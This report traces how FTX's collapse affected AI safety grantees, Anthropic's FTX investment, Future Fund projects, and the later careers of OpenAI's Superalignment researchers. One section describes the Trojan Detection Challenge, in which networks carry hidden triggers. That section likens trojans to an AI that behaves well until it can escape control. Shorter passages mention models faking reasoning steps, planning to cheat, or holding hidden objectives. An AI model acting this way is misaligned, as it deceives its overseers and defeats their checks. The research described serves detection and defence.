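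The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align advanced AI, decided to return its FTX money before anyone forced it to. It had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set aside the full amount until it could responsibly return it. ARC returned the money in 2024, after deducting its legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers working on catastrophic risks, told other grantees that it had also gone through settlement proceedings to return its FTX money.

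Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, made the largest known repayment by an effective altruism organisation. In December 2023 it announced that its American and British charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That is more than a third of the total in the examiner's report, assuming the report counted both payments.

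The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes* who had read the court papers thought the charity probably had no workable defence for keeping the 2022 money but a much better case for keeping the 2018 money. Some of those earlier payments were more than four years old, and it was less clear that FTX's sister company Alameda was insolvent when they were made.

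The settlement also mattered to people who had received FTX money through Effective Ventures. According to the same court papers, suing many of the smaller recipients would have been uneconomical. About $750,000 of the American charity's FTX money had been for the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures said it would not use other donors' gifts to the fund to pay the estate.

PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, received $6.5 million between May and September 2022 and refused to account for the money voluntarily. After a phone call and several emails failed to resolve the matter, the FTX estate went to the bankruptcy court in October 2023 to obtain documents. Neither side appears to have announced how the dispute ended, so it is unclear whether the centre repaid anything.

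The FTX estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Lightcone Infrastructure in 2024 over about $5 million. CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, was the legal sponsor of Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) also lists the FTX Foundation as a defendant. The bankrupt companies were therefore trying to recover money they believed was theirs, even where it had passed through a charity.

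Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, also runs Lightcone and disputed the amount. He said Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had paid towards a property purchase. The sale closed a week before the bankruptcy, and the company handling it still had the deposit because nobody was left at FTX to collect it. Lightcone offered about $700,000 to settle, but the estate rejected the offer without naming another figure. Habryka also asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, but it declined.

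Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* describes this as around half of what it had received from the Future Fund, though it is nearer 43% of the $4 million Habryka had cited earlier. Legal fees were roughly $600,000, or another 15%. The estate got more than twice the original offer, and Lightcone avoided a judgment it could not have paid.

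The estate kept pursuing large charities until the deadline. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reports two deals, together worth about $21 million, made less than two weeks before the deadline. One, for about $8 million, was with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. But suing did not guarantee a result. Wittenberg's *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (2025) reports that FTX agreed to drop six cases over $28.75 million in political donations.

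### Why Anthropic kept its $500 million

FTX's largest payment to an organisation working on AI safety was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. This was more than 15 times what the Future Fund committed to AI safety. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists the investment beside FTX's grants to ARC and Cornell University, which were in a very different position from Anthropic.

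Anthropic had given FTX shares in return for its investment, so the estate could raise money for creditors by selling them to other investors, and Anthropic did not have to return the cash. A judge approved the sale in February 2024 (Sullivan, 2024, *FTX Can Cash Out $500M Investment In AI Biz*). Even if the estate had shown that FTX intended to defraud its creditors, a company that had sold its shares in good faith at a fair price would have had a defence that a charity lacked.

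Researchers at Anthropic could therefore keep working with money that came from the same failed business as the Future Fund's grants. The legal difference between them and the grantees was whether FTX had received something it could sell, not the value of their research.

### Was it wrong to keep the money?

The deadline settled whether grantees legally had to return the money, but not whether they should. ARC thought its grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It called its decision to return the grant "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, particularly on projects they would not otherwise have started, and that had worse prospects of raising more.

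Habryka said he would probably have returned FTX's money if Lightcone had been able to, but it had run out of cash by early 2023. He thought bankruptcy law treated non-profits unfairly, and wanted its protection for gifts from individuals extended to gifts from companies and foundations. His critics replied that a charity had at least received some benefit from the money, whereas FTX's customers had received nothing. If the law protected recent corporate gifts, the owners of a failing company could give its remaining money to their favourite causes before creditors could claim it.

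The critics have the better argument about large, recent gifts from an insolvent company, but their argument is weaker when the recipient is an individual who has already done the work. A researcher paid $20,000 for five months' work could have earned that money elsewhere, and repaying it would mean having worked for nothing. A charity that funds research is in a different position, because it has already achieved some of what it wanted with the money, though its staff may still suffer if repayment forces it to cut jobs.

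Unspent money is harder to justify keeping. One grantee had received $33,000 and had about a fifth of it left when FTX collapsed. After the deadline, she decided to give up the rest, arguing that if people steal for a good cause, the cause should not benefit. But she was willing to count tax and the cost of moving home as money already spent. She emailed the estate for months without a reply, and planned to donate the money to a food charity instead, because FTX had shown little interest in American poverty.

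The estate's success in recovering assets complicates the case for repayment. ARC said it might reconsider if customers were unexpectedly made whole, and the estate later expected to pay them about 120% of their claims. But the estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin had risen roughly sixfold by 2025, so a customer who held bitcoin on the exchange could have their claim paid in full and still receive far less than the coins would have been worth.

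### How much research did the uncertainty hold up?

The threat of clawbacks probably delayed some research, but there is little evidence that it stopped much. ARC left $1.25 million unused for more than a year, but it had other donors. Individuals with no other income had a harder choice between stopping work to save the rest of their grant and spending it and risking a clawback. Nobody appears to have counted how many did each.

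Grantees also struggled to learn from one another. Open Philanthropy's lawyers warned them to assume that FTX's lawyers would read anything they posted online. Habryka said that every lawyer he interviewed advised him not to answer the estate yet, which he later thought was probably a mistake. People with similar grants therefore had little public information about what others had received or agreed to pay, and some may have held back money unnecessarily.

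The best-documented disruption was to organisations that support other researchers. Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the lawsuit against Lightcone, and put off plans for a new research institute partly because of it. Effective Ventures spent much of 2023 on an investigation into its relationship with FTX and on changes to its governance. It then began separating its projects into independent organisations, having seen the disadvantages of keeping so many in one legal entity.

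Settlements also used money that could have paid for new work. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation supplied the $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement, enough for 68 grants at the Long-Term Future Fund's median of $25,000. Most of it was an advance, which Tallinn expected to recover by withholding half of any future donations recommended for Lightcone until the total withheld reached $1.29 million. If those recommendations came to $1 million a year, Lightcone would still be paying in 2027 for its 2022 grants.

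## What became of the research the Future Fund had backed?

Following individual projects shows more about whether research survived than totals for replacement funding do, because a new grant may pay for different work and a funder may fail after the work is done. The FTX Future Fund's June 2022 update listed many of its grants and their purposes, five months before anyone knew which projects would lose money. Choosing projects from that list avoids favouring those that people remember because they succeeded.

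Seven of the Future Fund's AI grants went to a reasonable range of projects and people: a research tool, a university mathematician, a summer course, a survey, a competition and two individual researchers. Together they were worth up to $7.4 million, more than a third of what the fund had committed to AI by then. Two grants, to the non-profit AI lab Ought and to Cornell University, make up 88% of that money. The fund presented the seven as examples it found interesting or representative, so they are not a random sample.

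Six of the seven came from regrantors. The fund thought it would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities its regrantors found, whereas it had expected other funders to pay for most of the best grants its own staff found. If it was right, the funding for these six should have been unusually hard to replace.

The table adds two contests whose prizes the fund had promised to pay.

| Project | Promised | Did the fund pay? | Other money | What followed | Outcome |
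|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's research assistant, Elicit | $5M | Unclear | $9M from investors | Independent company with over 200,000 monthly users | Product migrated |
| Lionel Levine's alignment theory at Cornell | $1.5M | Unclear | $342,645 from Open Philanthropy | Unclear | Probably migrated in part |
| ML Safety Scholars course | Up to $490,000 | Yes, at least in part | Long-Term Future Fund grant to its manager | 63 graduates in 2022 | Finished before the collapse |
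| AI Impacts expert survey | Up to $250,000 | No | $345,000 from Open Philanthropy for a later survey | Further surveys in 2023 and 2024 | Persisted, then migrated |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Apparently not | Prize money from Open Philanthropy | Second contest in 2023 | Migrated |
| Andi Peng and Thomas Kwa | $42,600 and $37,500 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Worldview Prize | Prizes of up to $1.5M | Almost certainly not | Open Philanthropy's own contest | Winners chosen in 2023 | Migrated |
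| Inverse Scaling Prize | The prize pool | Unclear | $49,500 from Open Philanthropy | Unclear | Probably migrated |

What happened to a project depended heavily on how far along it was in November 2022. Some projects had already finished, some owed prizes that month, and others had years of work ahead.

### Work finished before the collapse

The Machine Learning Safety Scholars course ran in the summer of 2022. The Center for AI Safety designed it for students, mostly undergraduates, who wanted to work on AI safety but lacked the technical background. They spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and three on safety, and could then do an optional project.

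The Future Fund promised up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students on the ML Safety Scholars course. In *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, Woodside (2022) thanked the fund's regranting programme for its financial support, which is good evidence that the fund paid at least part of the grant. Woodside managed the course, first on a Long-Term Future Fund grant and then, for the second half of the work, as an employee of the centre.

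More than 450 people applied, and the centre admitted just over 100. Students could earn $4,500 over nine weeks, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. At the full rate, stipends for the 63 who graduated would have cost $283,500, so the course may not have needed the whole grant.

Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said a less important one. Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend. These answers probably make the course look better than it was, because the 41 students who dropped out didn't take the survey. Woodside planned another survey for the following spring to find out what the students were doing by then, which would be a better test of whether the course produced researchers.

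The course had already ended when FTX collapsed. The collapse could have made a repeat harder to fund, but the centre also had other reasons to change the format. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism and spent at least 30 hours a week running the course. A funder's collapse is therefore only one possible reason that a training programme is not repeated.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive, had also finished most of its work. In 2016 it had helped survey machine learning researchers about the future of AI, and it wanted to repeat the survey in 2022. Asking nearly the same questions makes it easier to tell whether experts have changed their minds. The Future Fund promised up to $250,000 to run, analyze and publish the survey.

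AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August and covered researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, about 17% of those invited. Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) shared the first findings on 4 August. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2059 of high-level machine intelligence, which roughly means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

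The Future Fund's money for the AI Impacts survey never arrived. In December, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that paying the participants had cost AI Impacts about $30,000, and offered the funder's share of the "moral credit" to anyone willing to cover it. They also thanked the fund's former staff for their encouragement, so the fund had helped the survey happen without paying for it. A list of the fund's paid grants would not include that contribution.

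AI Impacts could absorb the loss because it had other donors. Jaan Tallinn had just given it $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy (2022) had awarded it $364,893 that June, before the collapse. AI Impacts had about $662,000 left, enough for five to eight months, which implies spending of roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a month. At that rate, paying the participants took about a week to a week and a half of its budget, and the full $250,000 would have covered two or three months. But it had grown from two full-time staff to seven during 2022 and still needed at least $395,000 more for 2023.

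The survey later grew. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records a $345,000 grant in August 2023, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. This was more than the maximum the Future Fund had promised. That year AI Impacts added researchers from four more conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, almost four times as many as in 2022. The final paper appeared in October 2025, and its acknowledgements included Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Will MacAskill, three of the five people who had signed the Future Fund's resignation letter. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, said in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the 2024 results should be out soon.

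The 2022 survey continued without replacement funding, and other funders paid for the later ones. AI Impacts had an advantage over most Future Fund grantees because Open Philanthropy had supported it since at least November 2020 and already knew its work.

### Prizes due in November 2022

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) was a competition to find hidden behaviour in neural networks. A trojan makes a network behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a network might read road signs correctly unless a small coloured patch appears, in which case it reads every sign as a speed limit. Ordinary tests miss this because their images don't contain the patch. The organisers considered trojans the closest existing parallel to a future AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control.

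Earlier detectors could often find ordinary trojans, but researchers did not know how well these detectors would work if an attacker tried to hide one. To find out, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained thousands of small image-recognition networks for a contest (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). In the main task, contestants received labelled examples of clean and trojaned networks and had to classify new ones without seeing the triggers.

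The organisers scored detectors by how often they would rate a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. The best entries did far better than the existing methods:

| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a trojan | Detection score | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Identify the output it forces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
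| Locate its trigger | Overlap with the true location | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect trojans designed by another team | Detection score | 60.3% | 100% |

In the last and most informative result, one team designed trojans that were much harder for existing detectors to find, and other contestants then built detectors that found all of them. A trojan that escapes today's detectors may therefore still be detectable. Exness, the team with the best entry in the main task, used simple summary statistics of each network's internal parameters, which suggests that trojans are difficult to insert without leaving a trace.

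A real defender would have a harder job than the contestants, who had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from in the main task. Someone who downloads a model from the internet may have no known examples of the attack. The competition also used small networks and did not include language models.

The Trojan Detection Challenge ended on 4 November, a week before FTX's bankruptcy, and 70 teams had submitted entries. The organisers had promised in the contest's *FAQ* to name the winners that month and pay them as soon as possible afterwards. The Future Fund had committed $50,000, equal to the prize pool, but Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for providing the money.

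A later grant probably explains the change. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a $1,433,000 grant in February 2023. The description is mostly about a fellowship for philosophers, but the grant also supported prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, where the Trojan Detection Challenge took place. If so, Open Philanthropy approved the replacement about three months after the contest ended. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) shows that Mazeika ran the contest again from July to November 2023, with a $30,000 reward. The 2023 contest added a track for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to expose its weaknesses.

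In September 2022 the Future Fund announced the much more ambitious AI Worldview Prize, offering between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its views about AI. The fund was prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on judgements that it thought outsiders had not examined closely enough.

*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, 2022) listed probability estimates that entrants could win money by changing. They concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead gave a 15% chance that, if developers built AGI by 2070, people would lose control of it and this would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential. An analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and larger changes could win more. He also gave a 20% chance of AGI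 by 2043, and moving that to 10% or 45% would win the same amount. A panel of forecasters with strong records would independently review some entries in case the fund had judged them unfairly.

Some readers thought the prize rewarded too narrow a set of arguments. An essay could persuade the fund to work on a different part of the problem without changing any of the listed probabilities. One commenter pointed out that a tenfold change in the expected cost of solving alignment would affect the value of AI grants as much as cutting the risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would probably be easier to argue for. This is a good objection, because the fund wanted to learn how to spend its money and the risk was only one part of that decision.

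FTX went bankrupt seven weeks into the three-month contest. Writing in a personal capacity, Beckstead added a note saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes and advising entrants to save their work for a new contest at Open Philanthropy. One entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend another five. Another suggested that a replacement contest should offer more and smaller prizes, totalling about $1 million, because they thought few essays were likely to change experts' minds enough to win the largest ones.

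For its own contest, Open Philanthropy (2022) accepted work posted after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund's contest began, so people who had published early could enter without writing something new. Open Philanthropy selected the winners in 2023 and planned to announce them by the end of September, about nine months after the Future Fund's original deadline.

A typical entrant lost far less than the $1.5 million top prize. For example, someone with a 1% chance of winning $500,000 would have lost an opportunity worth $5,000 on average. The change of judge also mattered, because an essay written to persuade Beckstead might not persuade Open Philanthropy.

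The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Larger models usually perform better, but if their training text often repeats a misconception, for example, they may reproduce it more reliably than smaller models do. Such tasks matter for safety because they show that developers cannot assume a larger model will fix a fault.

Eight researchers, six of them affiliated with New York University, organised the contest on behalf of the Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR AI. The Future Fund provided the prize pool. Open Philanthropy recommended $49,500 to FAR AI to support the contest. In its short description of the grant, Open Philanthropy does not mention the Future Fund or say how much of the original pool the money replaced. FAR AI continued to operate, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $460,000 in July 2023.

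Prizes of this kind are easier to rescue than most research. The new funder knows the maximum cost and does not have to employ anyone or decide whether to renew a grant the next year. The entrants have also already done much of the work. Research that still needs several years of salaries is a bigger commitment.

### Ought and the supervision of reasoning

The largest of the seven grants was $5 million for Elicit, an AI research assistant built by Ought. By August 2022, Ought had ten staff and was trying to make AI useful for questions without a quick or clear test of success, such as the long-term effects of a policy. Ought designed Elicit around process supervision, which means supervising how an AI system reaches an answer.

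More commonly, trainers check only the final answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure. A trainer who knows the correct answer can reward the system for giving it, but the system might have guessed or relied on a badly designed trial. If nobody knows the answer, the trainer may reward whatever sounds most convincing.

With process supervision, the system works through smaller steps that people can check. It might search for trials of the drug, extract the number of patients and the result from each, exclude those without a proper comparison group, and combine the rest. The doctor can check whether the system copied a figure correctly or excluded a good trial, even if she would need weeks to answer the whole question unaided.

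Process supervision could help with alignment because a system trained only on results may achieve them in ways people would not accept. If people approve the steps, they have more chances to notice this. Process supervision is therefore one approach to scalable oversight, which later became a central part of OpenAI's Superalignment programme.

Process supervision requires dividing a problem into steps that a person can judge, which may not be possible for some problems, and checking every step takes time. A system could also display sensible steps that played little part in producing its answer. Developers may be tempted to go back to rewarding results if that makes their systems more capable. Ought could test whether process supervision could compete by building a useful product.

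It is unclear whether Ought received any of the Future Fund's $5 million. Ought had other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In August 2022, before FTX collapsed, it said it was experimenting with donations from Elicit's users and might launch commercial products, such as a service that would let research organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

Elicit later separated from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It announced that it had raised $9 million in seed funding, nearly twice what the Future Fund had promised, and had more than 200,000 users a month. According to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*, Ought said independence would let Elicit raise money and expand. Ought kept a stake in the company, which it thought made financial sense.

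Elicit therefore moved from charitable funding to private investment. FTX's collapse may have sped up the move, especially if the $5 million never arrived, but Ought's earlier plans make it plausible that Elicit would have become commercial anyway.

It is harder to tell how much of the alignment research moved with it. Elicit still divided a literature review into finding papers, extracting information and organising it into concepts, and users could check each stage against the papers themselves. Its 200,000 users are evidence that people found the tool helpful, but not that supervising each step would keep a much more capable AI system safe. A charity could fund a year of experiments on where process supervision fails, even if the results never improved the product. Elicit's investors had less reason to pay for that unless the same failures affected customers.

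### Research by Levine, Peng and Kwa

The Future Fund's $1.5 million grant to Cornell was for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor there, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Theorists try to state alignment problems precisely enough to prove something about them. For example, they might ask how many different goals are consistent with the choices an AI system has observed a person make, and how badly the system could behave in a new situation if it inferred the wrong goal. The main expense in this research is paying people, since it needs much less computing power than experiments on large models.

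The grant was one of 69 that the fund made from more than 1,700 applications to its open call. Again, it is unclear how much of it the fund paid. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records $342,645 for Levine's research on alignment and safety, about 23% of what the Future Fund had promised. The rescue grant for Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland was a similar size, but this does not prove that the Cornell grant had the same purpose.

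If the Future Fund paid nothing and Open Philanthropy's grant was meant to replace the Future Fund's, Levine's group was still about $1.16 million short. The shortfall would probably have mostly affected the students and collaborators the original grant was meant to support, some of whom may never have joined. Such a loss is hard to detect later because the professor can keep publishing on the subject while the group does less than it would have with the full grant.

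The grants to Andi Peng and Thomas Kwa were far smaller. Peng's $42,600 was for salary and computing power for alignment research, and Kwa's $37,500 was for research on AI safety. Both grants were among more than 30 for developing talent or changing careers, which ranged from $1,450 to $175,000.

The fund had approved the grants to Peng and Kwa by June, five months before it collapsed, so it had time to pay them. But it had also approved the AI Impacts grant by then and never paid it. The June list includes no specific research question for Peng or Kwa, so it is hard to match their grants to later papers. Even if either of them continued in AI safety, that would not show that the original project survived.

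Work funded by small personal grants like these was the most likely to stall. The better-documented cases are mostly organisations with staff, other donors and public records. None of the five organisational projects clearly stalled, but even if a quarter of the Future Fund's AI projects had, a random sample of five would include no stalled projects about 24% of the time.

### Other reasons the projects survived or ended

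Several projects also benefited from the timing of FTX's collapse. The surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release probably made it easier to raise money for a survey of AI experts or a research assistant built on language models.

Open Philanthropy might also have funded some of these projects if FTX had survived. It had given money to AI Impacts before the Future Fund existed. The Future Fund thought it would have made about 80% of its regrants by value even if it had given its regrantors' judgment no special weight, so other experienced funders could also have judged the larger projects worth funding.

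## Where did OpenAI's Superalignment researchers go?

OpenAI's Superalignment researchers are easier to trace than the Future Fund's grantees, because they published under their own names and most of those who left soon joined or started other well-known organisations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the team's best-known paper, lists 12 authors, including the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. This list is a good roster to follow because the paper appeared five months before OpenAI dissolved the team, so it does not favour people whose later careers went well.

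At least seven of the 12 had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Four of them joined Anthropic, one of its main rivals, and two started something of their own. Three others were still doing research at OpenAI about two years after the paper, and a fourth probably stayed.

| Researcher | Left OpenAI | Next known position | Later subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic, May 2024 | Alignment |
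| Collin Burns | By August 2024 | Anthropic, December 2024 | Alignment, then briefly a government post |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | By August 2024 | Anthropic | Alignment |
| Pavel Izmailov | Spring 2024, dismissed | Anthropic, May 2024 | Mainly reasoning |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Building superintelligence safely |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024, dismissed | Founded a hedge fund, June 2024 | Investment |
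| Jeff Wu | By August 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bowen Baker | Still there in January 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring models' reasoning |
| Leo Gao | Still there in November 2025 | OpenAI | Interpretability |
| Manas Joglekar | Apparently still there in December 2025 | OpenAI | Honesty |
| Adrien Ecoffet | Probably stayed | Probably OpenAI | Unclear |
| Yining Chen | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The roster covers only part of the team. The paper was a project of the team's generalization group, so the roster omits people who worked on other subjects. OpenAI still had about 25 team members to reassign after Leike and Sutskever left.

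### The researchers who left

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, Quartz reported. In his post, quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. According to Data Phoenix, Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would report to him. *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

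Kirchner also continued in alignment at Anthropic. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* mentions research on auditing language models for hidden objectives.

Burns, the paper's first author, had a longer gap between jobs. He had left OpenAI by August 2024, and MeriTalk, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that he started at Anthropic in December. His research topics changed little. The bibliography *Collin Burns* includes a June 2025 paper on eliciting language models' capabilities without supervision and a February 2026 paper on failures of generalization.

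In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates commercial AI systems, and then removed him. Khanna (2026), a letter from Congress to the department, says he was removed four days into the job. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that it picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. If the Post was right, Burns lost a government position because of the job that had let him continue his research after OpenAI. It is unclear where he has worked since.

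Counting Izmailov as one of four alignment researchers who moved to Anthropic would overstate how much alignment work moved with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed him along with Aschenbrenner, and that he was working on AI reasoning after a period on the safety team. OpenAI therefore did not end his alignment work by dissolving Superalignment. The Org's directory entry *Pavel Izmailov* lists him at Anthropic from May 2024. ICLR's *Keynote 6* (2025) says he would become an assistant professor at New York University that autumn. His website lists alignment among his interests, after reinforcement learning, reasoning and AI for science, and mentions that he contributed to two generations of Anthropic's Claude models.

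Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, according to Intelligibberish's *Karpathy Joins Anthropic*. It is hard to say whether this counts as staying in safety research, because the company aims to build superintelligence as well as make it safe.

Aschenbrenner lost two jobs in AI safety, the first at the Future Fund when FTX failed and the second on OpenAI's Superalignment team about a year and a half later. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile, quotes his description of the first loss: "from one day to the next, it was all gone". He joined OpenAI within months. The Future Fund's staff, like OpenAI's, had skills that AI companies wanted. Avital Balwit, another member of the fund's small team, became chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

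OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, weeks before it dissolved the team, and gave leaking as the reason. He said that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, that such sharing was normal at the company, and that OpenAI had really fired him for a memo criticising its security. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. In June he published a long essay predicting the rapid arrival of AGI and launched a hedge fund to invest based on that prediction.

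By October 2025 Aschenbrenner's fund was managing more than $1.5 billion of investors' money for profit. That was over 11 times the value of all the grants and investments the Future Fund had reported in its first update. He hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster with deep ties to the safety field, as director of research. A friend at Anthropic told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's fund was a way to gain a credible voice in finance. A former OpenAI governance researcher said that some people who worry about extinction risk thought he had sold out. Aschenbrenner has stopped doing the technical research that OpenAI employed him to do, even if his fund gives him influence over AI policy.

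Wu's next employer is unclear. His online résumé still lists OpenAI as his current employer, although he had left by August 2024.

### The researchers who stayed

Baker was still a research scientist at OpenAI in January 2026, when he appeared on The Neuron's *OpenAI Researcher Explains How AI Hides Its Thinking (w/ OpenAI’s Bowen Baker)* (2026). He discussed how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, for signs that it is planning to cheat.

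Gao led an OpenAI project on making the inner workings of language models easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) lists Baker as Gao's manager for the first part of the work. So at least two of the 12 *Weak-to-strong generalization* authors, Gao and Baker, kept working together at OpenAI after the company broke up their team.

Joglekar was the first author of a December 2025 OpenAI paper (cited in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) on training language models to be honest by having them confess. The evidence for Ecoffet is much weaker. The Org's *Adrien Ecoffet* lists him at OpenAI, but the entry is undated and describes research on a different subject, so it may be old.

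The people most closely involved in the paper were more likely to leave. OpenAI's announcement of the results, by Burns, Leike and colleagues, listed eight main authors separately from the other contributors. Six of the eight left, while Baker and Gao stayed. There is no clear sign that Chen, Ecoffet or Joglekar, who were among the other contributors, left in 2024. The pattern may not be real, because the numbers are small and prominent people are easier to trace. If it is real, OpenAI lost more of the team's experience than the number of departures suggests.

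### The wider departures of 2024

Safety staff outside the Superalignment team also left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight people who had left besides Leike and Sutskever: Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders.

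Kokotajlo made his count from outside the company after resigning in April, though he still had friends working on safety there. His total also depends on who qualifies as an AGI safety researcher, a group that included people on several teams. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that debate about the risks was crucial. It did not dispute Kokotajlo's count or give its own in the statement Goldman reported.

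It is harder to say how many people left because OpenAI dissolved the team, since Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had gone before it closed. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated and described people as "individually giving up". He said his own doubts began before the board crisis of November 2023. By 15 May 2024, two days before news of the closure, Fortune (2024) had already published an article on whether departures were depleting OpenAI's safety staff.

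AI researchers also change jobs often. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) describes three executives leaving another AI company, Thinking Machines, and joining OpenAI almost immediately. We would need turnover figures for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months to know whether safety researchers were unusually likely to leave in 2024. Losing nearly half of a specialist group in less than a year is still substantial, whatever the cause.

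### Why they were not stranded

Unlike FTX's grantees, OpenAI's researchers kept their income unless they resigned or were fired. Several rich companies also wanted people with their experience. Quartz reported that Anthropic had recently secured $4 billion from Amazon, 125 times what the Future Fund had committed to AI safety. Most of that money was not for safety research, but Anthropic could easily afford to hire a few more alignment researchers.

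OpenAI's troubles may have helped its Superalignment researchers find work. Fortune suggested that growing distrust of Altman was helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. FTX grantees had no similar advantage, because many of them needed new funding at the same time and no company benefited from providing it.

Some also had substantial shares in their employer. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had offered him about $1 million in stock options, according to HODL FM. That was more than six times the $158,000 the Future Fund had promised Korbinian Kettnaker for his entire PhD. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a researcher could be wealthy on paper and still depend on a salary. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had both discussed going public within a year or two, which would let their employees sell more of their shares.

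Leaving OpenAI or speaking freely about it could also cost employees equity. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and forfeit any unearned shares when they resign. OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and its exit documents contained a provision that could cancel shares they had already earned. When the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision and should not have included it. The company then released most former employees from the promise. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign.

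These terms make it harder to judge why people left. A researcher who resigned quietly before the release might have had no complaint or signed an agreement not to voice one. Leike criticised the company openly within days of leaving, but he was unusually prominent and could easily find another employer. Others may also have worried about how colleagues would see them. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports Aschenbrenner's claim that, before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI.

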